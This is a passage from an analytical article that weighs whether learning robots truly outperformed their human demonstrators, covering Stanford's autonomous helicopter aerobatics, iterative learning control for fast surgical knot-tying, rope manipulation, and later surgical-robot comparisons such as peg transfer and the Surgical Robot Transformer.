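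### Measurements that leave out the aerobatics pilot

In the 2008 paper by Coates and colleagues, the helicopter's position during repeated rolls had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres for the team's earlier controller. The new controller also used less thrust. These figures don't cleanly compare even the two learning methods, because the earlier controller of Abbeel and colleagues sent commands 10 times a second and the new one 20 times.

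In their 2010 paper, Abbeel and colleagues wrote that the earlier controller flew flips and rolls significantly less well than either the pilot or the new controller. This doesn't show whether the pilot or the new controller flew better. The new controller was steadier if the pilot's rolls had a standard deviation of 3 metres, but the pilot was steadier if it was 2 metres. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 paper gives that figure, or any other number for how accurately the pilot flew.

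The fall in RMS position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres is measured against the controller's own first attempt at following the target, so it doesn't compare the controller with the pilot either.

The researchers could have calculated the pilot's distance from the same target, but that would have been unfair because he never saw the target and was not trying to follow it. If he had flown a perfectly round loop 5 metres east of the target, his RMS error would have been 5 metres, almost three times the controller's, even though his loop might have been better. A fair comparison needs a measure that does not depend on the target, such as how round each loop is or how far the helicopter wanders during a series of flips.

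### Three demonstrations beside one autonomous flight

The direct comparison with the pilot consists of graphs. The 2008 paper has one, which shows an autonomous tic-toc together with the pilot's demonstrations, and Coates and colleagues concluded from it that their controller significantly outperformed him. Their graphs for flips and rolls show the earlier controller instead of the pilot. For the airshow loops, they plotted the pilot's demonstrations beside the reconstructed target, which is a computed path rather than a flight. They claimed in their abstract that the helicopter did better "in all cases", but their graphs support this only for the tic-toc.

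In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues published graphs for rolls, flips, tic-tocs and two complete airshows. Each graph shows three of the pilot's demonstrations, the target trajectory, and one autonomous flight that the researchers describe as representative. They concluded from these graphs that the autonomous flights followed the target closely, and typically more consistently than the pilot did. They do not explain how they chose the three demonstrations or the autonomous flight.

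Graphs that overlay several of the pilot's flights on a single autonomous flight can make the pilot look more erratic than the controller even when the two are equally consistent. If their errors were normally distributed with the same spread, three of the pilot's flights drawn on top of each other would form a band averaging about 1.7 standard deviations wide, while the single autonomous flight would be a line. A reader can avoid this problem by comparing each line separately with the target, but then has to accept the target as the right standard.

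The graphs of flips, rolls and tic-tocs are better evidence than those of the airshows because the helicopter repeats the maneuver many times in one flight, which allows the repetitions to be compared. It does not stop to hover between repetitions, so it cannot use a pause to correct the errors of one before starting the next. However, all the repetitions in a flight come from the same day and the same wind.

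### The pilot's verdict

The pilot, Garett Oku, also judged the flights. In a 2007 workshop abstract, Coates and colleagues claimed, based on his evaluation, that the helicopter's performance matched or exceeded his. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues reported that he agreed the controller flew better than he could in his demonstrations. A 2008 Palo Alto Daily News article, *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*, reported Oku as saying that the helicopter had become smoother and more consistent than he was.

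The pilot's judgment is stronger evidence than it might seem, because the target trajectory is supposed to represent what he was trying to do, and he knows that best. An expert also has little obvious reason to exaggerate how well a machine flies compared with him.

However, Oku built and flew the helicopters and knew which flights were his, so he was not an outside judge. The published accounts don't include scores from him for individual flights or maneuvers, so it is unclear how strongly he preferred the controller's version of each maneuver, or whether he thought some were about equal.

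The two versions of the pilot's verdict also differ in scope. The 2010 paper compares the controller with his demonstrations, while the newspaper article compares it with what he *can* do. He is a credible judge of both, but only the demonstrations were recorded, and nobody published a trial in which he tried to beat the controller after watching it fly.

The controller probably flew these routines more consistently than Oku did in his demonstrations, since the graphs and his opinion both support this. The size of the difference is unknown.

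The comparison also involves only one pilot. The papers refer to a single expert, and Stanford University's project page lists Oku as the only pilot from November 2006 onwards, although the university's press release, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*, mentions "Oku and other pilots" flying airshow routines for the recordings. Other top pilots might fly more or less consistently than he does.

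### How the wording changed

The claim varied between publications and sometimes within one. Besides the conference and journal papers, Coates, Abbeel and Ng published a magazine article, *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* (2009), in Communications of the ACM. It was printed with *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a *Technical Perspective* commentary on the work.

| Publication | Claim about the helicopter |
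|---|---|
| 2007 workshop abstract, Coates and colleagues | Meets or exceeds the expert, in the expert's own evaluation |
| 2008 conference paper, Coates and colleagues, abstract | Exceeds the expert's demonstrations in all cases |
| The same paper, introduction | Flies as well as the expert, and often better |
| 2008 press release, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* | Flies the routine better and more consistently than Oku |
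| 2009 magazine article, *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, abstract | Meets or exceeds the team's own expert |
| 2009 commentary, *Technical Perspective* | Flies aerobatics of "superhuman quality" |
| 2010 journal paper, Abbeel and colleagues, abstract | Flies as well as the expert, and often better |
| The same paper, discussion | Is nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most of the maneuvers |
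| The same paper, conclusion | Flies at the same level as expert human pilots |

The abstract and introduction of the 2008 paper need not contradict each other, because the abstract compares the helicopter with the pilot's demonstrations, while the introduction compares it with the pilot. A controller could beat every demonstration and still only equal the pilot's best flying. But Coates and colleagues do not draw this distinction, and they could not have tested it with their data.

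"Superhuman" is the strongest claim and has the least support. The commentary contains no measurements of its own, and a comparison with one pilot cannot show that a machine flies better than people in general. Ng was more careful in the press release. He said that people would need controllers that fly perhaps as well as the best human pilots before trusting them with critical missions, and that the Stanford helicopters had taken a large step in that direction. In the same release, Eric Feron, a Georgia Tech professor who had worked on autonomous helicopters at MIT, praised the learning method and said that the range of maneuvers was by far the largest in the field. The release doesn't quote him on whether the helicopter flew better than Oku.

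### Engine-off landings

In *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2008) presented the first controller to land a radio-controlled helicopter by autorotation. They claim in the abstract that it was the first, but do not claim there that it outflew the pilot.

The test was thorough by the standards of this work. In each of 25 trials, the helicopter started from an autonomous hover, flew forward for two seconds, and then lost engine power, with the engine idling but disconnected from the rotor by a clutch. The helicopter glided at about 8 metres per second forwards and 5 downwards. At 9 metres above the ground, the controller began its slowed-down version of the pilot's flare, and at half a metre it levelled the helicopter and let it settle. All the landings were gentle and caused no damage.

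Twenty-five successes in a row are good evidence that the controller works, but weaker evidence that it is better than a skilled pilot. If the landings were independent and equally difficult, a pilot who lands safely 95 percent of the time would have a 28 percent chance of the same run ($0.95^{25}$). A controller with a failure rate as high as 11 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of landing safely 25 times in a row. The 2010 paper does not give the pilot's record of successes and failures, which is needed to rank the two.

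Rotor speed would have allowed a more precise comparison. If the rotor turns too slowly, the helicopter becomes hard or impossible to control. In separate long glides, the controller usually kept the rotor within 30 revolutions per minute of its target of 1,200. The researchers used ten minutes of the pilot's autorotations to fit their model of the rotor's speed, but did not report how steady the speed was in those recordings.

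### Chaos

Because the researchers built chaos from the pilot's ordinary flips, there was no demonstration of the maneuver for the controller to beat.

The pilot could fly the chaos maneuver himself, however, and the team's flight logs from August 2008 include him doing so. The autonomous version improved on what he had taught the helicopter, but not necessarily on his own flying.

According to Abbeel and colleagues, a helicopter's orientation in a proper chaos should change smoothly without ever appearing to repeat, but human pilots often fall into a rhythm that links the spins to the flips. A controller might do better because it doesn't have this habit, but spinning at a constant rate can still produce a repeating pattern. At the chosen 320 degrees per second, one spin takes 1.125 seconds. If each flip took exactly twice as long, the helicopter would return to the same orientation after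 every flip. The researchers plotted the controls, rotation rates and position during a long autonomous chaos, but they did not measure how often the orientation repeated or compare the flight with a human attempt.

### What the pilot could see

The pilot and the controller worked from different information, which may explain much of the difference in how well they held position. The aerobatic helicopters were about 1.35 metres long, so from 40 metres away one looks about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. Drifting 2 metres sideways moves it almost 3 degrees across the pilot's view, which is easy to notice, but drifting 2 metres directly away makes it look only about 5 percent smaller.

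The computer had less difficulty judging the helicopter's distance because it combined the views of two or more cameras at known places on the ground. A person's eyes are only about 6 centimetres apart, too close together to judge depth well so far away. Sensors on the helicopter also sent the computer acceleration and rotation readings 333 times a second.

The helicopter's better sensors do not refute the claim that it flew better than its pilot, but they weaken the inference that it did so *because* it had worked out his intention. Oku may have known exactly where the helicopter should be but been unable to see that it was 2 metres off. A live display of its drift, or a tone that rose as it moved away, would have given him some of the same information and helped to separate the two explanations.

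In the landings, the researchers gave the controller a slower flare than the pilot's to suit its sensors. This was sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to say that the controller and the pilot were performing the same task.

### Consistency and skill

Consistency is a large part of what the researchers meant by flying better. It matters in a set routine, where a helicopter should fly the second loop like the first, but a consistent helicopter can still be inaccurate. A helicopter that always flips at the same point, 4 metres from the intended spot, is perfectly consistent but less accurate than one that flips anywhere within 3 metres of the spot.

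According to the press release, the researchers found it difficult to specify what "flying well" means, and settled on whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow. Taken literally, that definition means nothing can fly better than the expert. To claim an improvement, the researchers needed another standard, and they used the flight that the pilot was trying to make. But their own algorithm estimated that flight, with some added advice. Following the estimate closely counts as better flying only if the estimate is right, so Oku's opinion matters more than the measured distance from the target.

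The airshow also did not test a pilot's ability to fly an unfamiliar helicopter. Coates said in the press release that Oku could pick up a helicopter he had never seen and fly amazing aerobatics with it, whereas the controller first needed a baseline model and a set of demonstrations. Abbeel and colleagues argue that the contrast is smaller than it looks once the controller has learned a routine. After a modest change to the aircraft, the controller can adjust its model from a few flights, which they compare to the short "feeling out" period a human pilot needs.

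### Videos, logs and a test nobody ran

Coates and colleagues published more material than was usual. Their camera footage of the autonomous airshow, tic-tocs, flips and rolls leaves no doubt that the helicopter flew them. They also posted computer animations of the pilot's recorded flights and of an autonomous flight next to its target. A viewer can compare the animations, but the team did not post a video that shows the pilot and the controller flying the same maneuver together.

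The flight logs that Abbeel and colleagues described in 2010 include flips, loops, tic-tocs and chaos, but all the flights are Oku's. Other researchers can therefore measure how steadily he flew, but they have no logs of autonomous flights to compare with his. He made these flights to cover a wide range of the helicopter's behaviour, so they may not show his best aerobatics.

The project page also lists a June 2007 video of autonomous flips learned from a single demonstration and a September 2007 video of flips learned from several. Measurements of these two flights would be direct evidence of whether combining demonstrations improved the flying, but they would not be conclusive because the team may have changed other parts of the system over the summer.

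The researchers could easily have run a blind comparison. Their software could already animate a recorded flight, so they could have shown experienced competition judges pairs of animations without revealing who was flying. If the pilot and the controller were equally good, a judge would prefer the controller on all five tasks in the 2010 paper only 1 time in 32, or about 3 percent. Some judges might have recognised the machine by its regularity, but even an imperfect test would have been better evidence than graphs that the researchers chose and interpreted themselves.

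### Reliability

When Abbeel and colleagues discussed whether they could guarantee that the controller would cope with disturbances, they claimed only that it was nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most of the maneuvers. They based this on many successful flights and extensive simulation, and pointed out that people have no better guarantee for a human pilot. They did not publish a count of failed flights.

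The Palo Alto Daily News article describes one failure, in which shifting clouds caused the tracking camera to lose sight of the helicopter, the computer sounded an alarm, and the researchers took over and landed it safely. The article adds that a sudden gust could still throw the helicopter off because it had no way to sense wind. During autonomous flight, a safety pilot on the ground held down a switch on the radio transmitter to pass the computer's commands to the helicopter, and could take back control by letting go.

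## How did a surgical robot tie a knot faster than the people who guided it?

The helicopter researchers wanted to fly an aerobatic routine at its normal pace, but Van den Berg and colleagues took only the shape of a motion from human demonstrations and then ran it much faster than anyone had demonstrated. This account of their experiment is based on the abstract of the 2010 paper and the slides from Abbeel's 2011 talk.

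People taught the robot the figure eight and the surgical knot by moving its arms by hand, which roboticists call *backdriving* because the person's hand turns the motors. The robot then repeated a smoothed version of each motion, called the reference path, at increasing speeds while a variant of iterative learning control corrected its commands.

Abbeel's slides show two robots with six degrees of freedom, enough to place a tool at any position and angle within reach. The robots carried instrument tips from the da Vinci, a commercial surgical robot. The long-term aim was an assistant that does menial tasks while a surgeon does the major work.

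It is easy to retell the result as a robot that sutured 7 to 10 times faster than surgeons. The abstract reports no race against surgeons and mentions no patients, and neither it nor the slides identify the people who guided the arms as surgeons. (The slides do refer to "expert demonstrations", but in a conclusion that covers the helicopters as well.)

Within those limits the claim is strong, because it compares the robot with the best demonstration rather than the average. But the robot was faster because the researchers chose to raise its speed, not because it learned to be fast from the demonstrations. The difficult part was keeping the arms on the path as the speed increased.

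### Correcting a motion between attempts

Iterative learning control is nearly fifty years old and suits any machine that repeats one motion from the same starting point, such as a factory robot that moves parts onto a conveyor. After each attempt, the computer compares the whole recorded motion with the reference path and adjusts the commands for the next attempt. Rogers, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Learning Control*, give this simple version of the rule:

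$$u_{k+1}(t)=u_k(t)+\gamma\,e_k(t+1),\qquad e_k(t)=r(t)-y_k(t)$$

Here $u_k(t)$ is the command at moment $t$ of attempt $k$, $r(t)$ is the position the robot should have at that moment, $y_k(t)$ is the position it reached, and $e_k(t)$ is the error. The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. The rule uses the error at $t+1$ because a command takes a moment to have an effect. An ordinary feedback controller cannot do this because it can react only to errors that have already happened. Iterative learning control has a recording of the whole last attempt, so it can change the command before the point where the arm went wrong.

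To see why the error shrinks, look at a single moment and suppose that the position is $y=bu+d$. The number $b$ describes how strongly the arm responds to a command, and $d$ is a disturbance that is the same every time, such as the pull of gravity. Putting the corrected command into this formula gives

$$e_{k+1}=(1-b\gamma)\,e_k$$

In an invented example, the arm starts 8 mm off its path and $b\gamma$ is 0.5. Each correction halves the error, to 4 mm, then 2 mm, then 1 mm. If $b\gamma$ is 1.5, the arm overshoots each time but still gets closer, with the error going from 8 mm to −4, 2 and then −1 mm. If $b\gamma$ is 2.5, the error grows from 8 mm to −12 and then 18 mm.

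The method works in this simple case whenever $b\gamma$ is between 0 and 2, so the researchers need only a rough idea of how the arm responds and don't need to know $d$. Rogers and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated machine that learns to follow a wave. It learns with every value of $\gamma$ they try, from 0.5 to 1.5, though at different rates.

A real arm is harder to correct because a command also affects the rest of the motion. The error can grow for several attempts before it starts to shrink. Engineers often filter the corrections to limit this growth, but then a small error usually remains permanently.

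The rule also assumes that the errors repeat. Suppose each attempt in the example has an additional random error of 0.5 mm. The total error then settles at about 0.58 mm (RMS), slightly worse than the random error alone, because each correction partly responds to a random error that will not happen again. Combining the helicopter pilot's flights, by contrast, reduced errors that varied between flights but kept the ones that recurred. A robot can use both methods, first combining demonstrations to clean up the path and then removing its own recurring errors in following it. But iterative learning control treats the reference path as correct, so if all the guides made the same unnecessary detour, the robot would learn to reproduce it precisely.

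### Why speed is hard

If a robot follows the same path $c$ times as fast, all its speeds are $c$ times as high and all its accelerations are $c^2$ times as high. In symbols, if $q(t)$ is the original motion, the faster one is

$$q_c(t)=q(ct),\qquad \dot q_c(t)=c\,\dot q(ct),\qquad \ddot q_c(t)=c^2\,\ddot q(ct)$$

The acceleration needed to follow a given path rises with the square of the speed, so running a motion at 7 times the speed takes 49 times the acceleration, and 10 times the speed takes 100 times. For example, a tool that moves at 5 cm per second around a loop with a radius of 5 cm accelerates towards the centre at 0.05 metres per second squared. At 10 times the speed, it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of a falling object.

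Hollerbach (1983), in *Dynamic Scaling of Manipulator Trajectories*, used a scaling property of this kind to check whether a robot's motors are strong enough for a planned motion, and to adjust the motion if they aren't. The torque that the joints need, leaving out friction, is

$$\tau=M(q)\ddot q+C(q,\dot q)\dot q+G(q)$$

The first term accounts for accelerating the arm's mass, the second for effects such as centrifugal force, and the third for holding the arm up against gravity. Speeding up the motion by a factor of $c$ multiplies the first two terms by $c^2$ but leaves the gravity term unchanged. *FACTO* (2026), a method for planning the motions of robot arms, uses the same equation. It plans the path first and then estimates how long the motion should take, given limits on the joints' speed and torque.

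A robot may not need motors 49 or 100 times as strong to move 7 or 10 times as fast, because the torque needed to hold its arm up against gravity does not grow with speed. Suppose a joint needs 2 newton-metres to hold the arm up and only 0.1 to move it at the demonstrated speed. At 7 times that speed, the joint needs 4.9 newton-metres for the movement and 6.9 in total, about 3.3 times the original 2.1. At 10 times the speed, it needs 12 in total, or 5.7 times the original. A slow demonstration therefore leaves a lot of room for a speed-up if the motors are not already near their limit.

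Timing errors also get worse at higher speeds. If an arm responds 20 milliseconds late, a tool moving at 5 cm per second is 1 mm behind its target, but at 50 cm per second it is 10 mm behind and could easily miss a loop of thread. Iterative learning control is well suited to this error because the delay is about the same every time, so the computer can learn to send the command early.

The gradual increase in speed makes sense for the same reason. Iterative learning control needs a first attempt that is fairly close to the target, and commands that work at one speed are a good first guess for a slightly higher one. A 10 percent increase in speed raises the accelerations by 21 percent, and 25 such steps are enough to go from the demonstrated speed to more than 10 times that speed. (The size of these steps is only an illustration.)

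Smoothness is often measured by *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk grows with the cube of speed, so the same path at 10 times the speed has 1,000 times the jerk. By that measure, a fast motion would look far rougher than the slow one it came from, unless the researchers adjusted for the difference in duration. The finding that the robot moved more smoothly than its guides most plausibly means that it removed their hesitations and small wobbles.

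### A robot that could not see the thread

Abbeel listed three limitations: the robots' lack of vision, their need for the same starting conditions, and the hardware. The first two closely match how the method works. Iterative learning control uses errors from one attempt to correct the next, so it cannot respond when a thread slips for the first time halfway through a knot. The robot could follow its path perfectly and still miss the thread.

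Speed adds to this problem. The thread mostly goes where the tools pull it when they move slowly, but at high speed its momentum can make it swing wide or whip round. So even if the arms repeat a path exactly at 10 times the speed, the thread may not follow its original path. Neither the abstract nor the slides include the success rate for the fast knots.

Replaying a recorded motion can be unreliable even at normal speed. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks, and the robot then replayed each recording under the same conditions. When people had guided the arm by hand, the replay succeeded 88 percent of the time at picking up a peg but only 58 percent of the time at wrapping a cable around a fixture. Typical failures included slipping grasps and incomplete wraps. These figures do not carry over to the surgical robot,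 because most of the people were new to guiding a robot and the robot did not practise between replays. They suggest, however, that flexible objects such as cable are hard to handle by following a recorded path.

The method is also hard to use in an operation because the robot has to practice first. *Differentiable Iterative Learning Control for Black-Box Position-Commanded Manipulators* (2026) points out that every correction requires a complete run on the physical robot, so a robot that learns slowly makes more inaccurate motions. A surgical robot would have to make those mistakes on a practice model, and the thread and tissue in the patient would then have to be arranged in nearly the same way as in the model. Abbeel's slides list adapting to the environment as further work.

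### How much does guiding a robot slow a person down?

A hospital would want to know how the robot compares with a surgeon tying the knot with familiar tools. Suppose guiding the robot's arms through a knot takes $h$ times as long as tying it by hand. A robot that is 7 to 10 times as fast as its guides is then $7/h$ to $10/h$ times as fast as a person working by hand. That makes the robot 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast if $h$ is 3, but no faster if $h$ is 10 or more.

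Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, measured this kind of handicap in simulated eye surgery. Their 16 participants were three eye surgeons, six trainees and seven people without surgical training. Each had to touch five targets on a simulated retina with the tip of an instrument, once holding the instrument and once controlling a robot that held it, in either order. The instrument, model eye and entry hole were the same both times, so only the means of control differed.

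By the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds through the robot. The participants reached all five targets both ways without injuring the simulated retina, but with the robot they moved the instrument at a quarter of the speed and made 3.5 times as many separate movements.

Most of this slowdown came from the robot's speed limit. The robot could turn the instrument no faster than 1.5 degrees per second because it lost accuracy above that, while people working by hand reached 14.4 degrees per second. The slowdown was also still shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt. Hoxha and colleagues had designed the control device themselves, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

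The people who guided the surgical robot pushed its arms directly, so they had to overcome the arms' weight and friction, but they did not have to work through a remote control with a low speed limit. The threefold slowdown in the eye experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can make people much slower without making them fail, but we can't reliably use it to estimate how much the robot slowed its guides in 2010.

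Other recent experiments also found that people worked more slowly by remote control. *RoboPaint* (2026) compares how long trained operators took to do tasks with their own hands and by remote control. Remote control took 2.57 times as long for picking up and placing an object, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks, with the largest gaps in two-handed work such as folding clothes. In *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten people either dragged a robot arm by a handle or steered it from a distance with a tracked phone, while a camera copied their finger movements to the robot's hand. Dragging was faster in all five tasks, as it was in the experiment by Vanc and colleagues.

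| Experiment | Faster method | Slower method | Time taken by the slower method, as a multiple of the faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxha and colleagues | Holding the instrument | Remote control | 3.0 |
| *RoboPaint* | Using one's own hands | Remote control | 2.6 to 5.3 |
| Vanc and colleagues | Guiding the arm by hand | Joystick or hand gestures | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | Guiding the arm by hand | Remote control with a phone | 1.8 to 4.8 |

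Guiding an arm directly is clearly quicker than remote control, so the 2010 demonstrators were probably slowed less than in the worst of these remote-control results. If so, the robot tied the knot faster than bare hands would have. This is only a guess, because none of the four experiments timed the same task with both bare hands and a guided arm, and guiding two arms through a knot is likely harder than guiding one arm to a peg.

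The guides may also have been working more slowly than they could. Kim and colleagues told people to complete as many successful repetitions as they could in two or three minutes, so their times show roughly how fast people can work. The 2010 abstract mentions no such instruction. Someone recording a path for a robot has good reason to move slowly and carefully, especially if the robot will add the speed later. A robot that beats the guides' recorded time by a factor of 7 has therefore not necessarily beaten their fastest possible time.

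### Learning a knot from a bare hand

In *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control* (Suresh and Atkeson, 2026), a person demonstrated a "flying knot" by hand instead of through a robot. In this knot, one hand flicks a hanging rope upwards and twists it into a loop, and the end of the rope then flips through the loop. The person tied it once while motion-capture cameras tracked the hand and 11 points along the rope.

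A robot arm that tried to copy the person's hand could not tie the knot. The hand moved too fast for the robot's joints, so the arm followed a different path and the rope did not form the knot. The researchers set the robot's eventual movement to last as long as the demonstration, so the result is not a claim of superhuman speed. Compared with the surgical robot, this case shows how much a speed comparison can depend on whether people demonstrate with their own hands or through a machine.

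The robot learned to tie the knot by correcting the rope's motion. After each attempt, the computer compared the rope's shape and speed with those in the demonstration, but only at the moment the rope struck itself. It then used a simplified simulation of the rope to estimate how to change the arm's movement to reduce the difference. The arm could depart from the person's hand path if that brought the rope closer to the right shape.

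When Suresh and Atkeson gave equal weight to errors throughout the motion up to the collision, the knot failed because the robot reduced early errors that hardly mattered at the expense of the error at the collision, which did. The researchers chose the moment of collision by hand, following instructional videos for people. Like the advice in the helicopter work, this was human knowledge that the demonstration alone did not supply.

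The only demonstration used a cotton cord, but the robot learned the knot within 10 attempts on each of seven ropes, including soft cotton cord, a steel chain and rubber tubing. The simulation used the same settings for all seven. When the researchers reduced the simulated stiffness to a hundredth of its usual value, the robot still learned the knot on the original rope in four attempts. At a thousandth, it failed to learn the knot within 10. This fits the simple formula for iterative learning control, which works with a rough model of how the machine responds but fails with a very wrong one.

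Once the robot found a successful movement, it tied the knot in all 40 repetitions in each condition tested. Forty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent, but a claim about knot-tying needs repeated trials like these. The researchers stopped the learning after the first success because further corrections sometimes made the robot fail again.

Like the surgical robot, the rope robot had the weakness that it did not adjust its movement partway through an attempt. Its cameras measured the rope so that the computer could correct the next attempt. Each attempt also began with the rope hanging still. A movement learned on one rope usually needed another two to five attempts to work on a different one, and in three of the rope pairings ten attempts were not enough.

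## Have later surgical robots outperformed surgeons?

Van den Berg and colleagues compared their robot only with the people who had guided its arms. Since then, researchers have tested surgical robots against people with surgical training, and some robots were faster or more consistent. The robots that most clearly outperformed people followed motions planned by software. Robots trained on human demonstrations have so far come closer to matching surgeons than to outperforming them.

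### Peg transfer

The most detailed comparison uses peg transfer, an exercise from a standard training course for keyhole surgery. The trainee moves six small triangular blocks from pegs on the left of a board to pegs on the right and then back, making 12 transfers. In the full exercise, one instrument lifts each block and passes it to the other, which places it on the new peg. Surgical residents who do well at this also tend to do better in real keyhole operations, so it is a reasonable test of a small part of surgical skill.

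In *Superhuman Surgical Peg Transfer Using Depth-Sensing and Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Hwang, Thananjeyan and colleagues automated the peg transfer exercise on a research version of the da Vinci robot. They tested three variants: one arm moving all the blocks, two arms moving separate blocks in parallel, and the full exercise, in which one arm hands each block to the other.

Nobody demonstrated the exercise to the robot. A depth camera located the blocks, and a program calculated the motions. The researchers used machine learning only to correct a fault in the arms.

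The fault comes from the cables that connect the motors to the instrument's joints. They stretch and rub, so a joint's actual position often differs from the one the motor's sensor indicates, by an amount that depends on how the arm has just moved. In the wrist joints, typical errors were 0.15 to 0.26 radians, or about 9 to 15 degrees. A surgeon at the controls sees the instrument miss and adjusts, but a program that relies on the motor sensors doesn't correct for the error.

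To measure the errors, the researchers attached coloured balls to each instrument, so that the depth camera could record where its joints really were. A person had earlier steered the arm through random movements, and the robot replayed these with the balls attached. In 24 minutes this produced 2,809 pairs of commanded and actual positions. The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network, a type that takes earlier inputs into account, to predict the position $f(u)$ that a command $u$ will produce after the arm's recent movements. To bring a joint to the position $q^*$, the controller starts with $u=q^*$ and repeats

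$$u\leftarrow u+\alpha\,[\,q^*-f(u)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction. This is almost the same rule as in iterative learning control, except that the error comes from a prediction instead of an attempt on the real robot. Suppose that a joint should be at 1.0 radians but the network predicts that this command will bring it only to 0.8. If $\alpha$ is 1, the next command is 1.2, and if the slack still takes up 0.2 radians, the joint arrives at 1.0. The robot therefore doesn't have to practise each motion, and it can cope with blocks in new places.

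The robot failed at 40 of 60 handovers without the correction and at none with it. As with the hovering helicopter of 2003, the human movements supplied data only on how the machine responds to commands, not on how to move a block.

For each transfer, the program chose four points: the grasp, a point above the old peg, a point above the new peg, and the release. It joined them with smooth curves and searched for the shortest total time that kept every joint within its speed and acceleration limits. In the one-arm variant, this planning reduced the average time by 10 percent.

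### The robot against a surgical resident

In the preprint, the robot competed with one surgical resident and one untrained person, each attempting up to 120 transfers per variant.

| Variant | Resident's average time | Robot's average time | Resident's failures | Robot's failures | Untrained person's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | 4.8 s | Slower than the resident | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Two arms in parallel | About 4.5 s | About 3.5 s | 2 | 2 | 1 |
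| Handover | 8.6 s | 8.1 s | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The robot was slower than the resident with one arm but faster whenever the task needed two. This fits Hwang and colleagues' explanation that people have trouble doing two things at once, while a computer can run both arms in parallel. In the handover variant, the robot can start picking up the next block while it places the current one.

The robot also used an easier handover. The resident turned each block so that the other gripper could take it from the opposite side, while the robot held the same side with both grippers, without turning the block. All eight of the resident's failures in this variant happened during the handover. Part of the robot's lead may therefore come from a better method, which a person might be able to copy.

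Hwang and colleagues claimed in the preprint that the robot was "superhuman" in both speed and success. Its lead over the surgeon in speed is small but adds up to about 6 seconds over 12 handover transfers. Its lead in success, 94.1 percent against 93.2, is a difference of one block. The success rate is hard to call superhuman because the untrained person, by working slowly, failed less often than either the robot or the surgeon in both two-arm variants.

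The comparison is fairer than the one in 2010 because the resident used the robot's normal controls, as surgeons do when they operate on patients with a da Vinci. The resident, Danyal Fer, had performed more than 900 operations. He also co-wrote the paper, which might have biased the comparison, but the measures leave little room for judgement, and he beat the robot when using one arm.

For the journal version, the researchers enlarged the study to 3,384 transfers. Nine volunteers made 1,944 of these after five minutes of instruction and no practice. The resident and three versions of the robot made the other 1,440. Two of those versions lacked the planned motions, the cable correction, or both.

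The extra data changed the claim. On the project page for *Superhuman Bilateral Surgical Peg Transfer*, Hwang, Ichnowski and colleagues describe the robot's accuracy as on par with the resident's and call only its speed and consistency "superhuman". The robot was faster than the resident in both two-arm variants and moved its instruments about as far as he did. Its results varied less from trial to trial, and it had no collisions in any of the three variants, whereas the resident and the volunteers had some in each. Collisions may be the most relevant of these measures for surgery, because an instrument that hits the wrong thing can injure the patient.

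The researchers also toned down the paper's title, which begins with "Superhuman" in the preprint but uses "Can Exceed" in the journal. Hwang and the laboratory's head, Ken Goldberg, called the study preliminary and noted that it took place in a controlled environment, according to *Goldberg's AUTOLab reports significant advance in robotic surgery*, a notice from CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

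The result is good evidence that a robot can beat an experienced surgical resident at a two-handed exercise with rigid blocks and known pegs. Nobody taught the robot the task, so the result isn't evidence that a learner can surpass its teacher.

### What is a failure worth?

Hwang and colleagues describe an earlier peg-transfer experiment with a less clear result. Rosen and Ma (2015) had a robot move three blocks in one direction with one arm, 20 times. The robot averaged 8.3 seconds per block and succeeded 93.3 percent of the time. A person operating the robot by remote control took 16.3 seconds per block but succeeded every time.

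The robot saved 8 seconds per block and failed about once in 15 blocks, so it saved about 120 seconds for every failure. It was faster overall if correcting a failure takes less than two minutes. Picking up a dropped block from a training board takes a few seconds, but a surgeon might need much longer than two minutes to find a needle dropped inside a patient, and some mistakes can't be undone.

### Learning from demonstrations on the da Vinci

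In 2024, a team from Johns Hopkins and Stanford presented the Surgical Robot Transformer, which learned by behavioural cloning. One person operated a da Vinci through 224 tissue lifts, 250 needle handovers and 500 knots, and the team trained a neural network to turn camera images into movements like the operator's. Unlike the knot-tying robot of 2010, this robot could detect the thread, and it tied 18 of 20 knots.

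Slack and inaccurate joint sensors caused problems here too. When the team trained the network to output absolute positions, the robot tied none of its 20 knots. It succeeded after the team switched to movements relative to the instrument's current position, which the robot could carry out much more consistently. This reduced the effect of the error, which Hwang and colleagues had instead measured and corrected.

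The experiments did not compare the robot with a surgeon, so they could not show that it was better than one, or even as good. The press coverage went further. Fox News' *Robots outperform human surgeons by just watching videos* supports its headline only with the statement that the robot performed the tasks "as proficiently as human surgeons". Neuroscience News' *Robots Trained by Video* likewise says the robot is as skilful as human doctors.

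The Fox News article is also misleading about the training. One person recorded all 974 demonstrations in a laboratory, but the article describes videos from actual operations and the collective experience of many skilled surgeons, who together might teach the robot to surpass any one of them. The experiment did not test whether a robot can combine the skills of many surgeons, though that is a reasonable hope for the future.

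### Clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a longer piece of surgery in *SRT-H*. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon closes off an artery and the bile duct with three clips each, then cuts between the clips. The robot, SRT-H, did this successfully on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were used in training. Nobody corrected it, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools.

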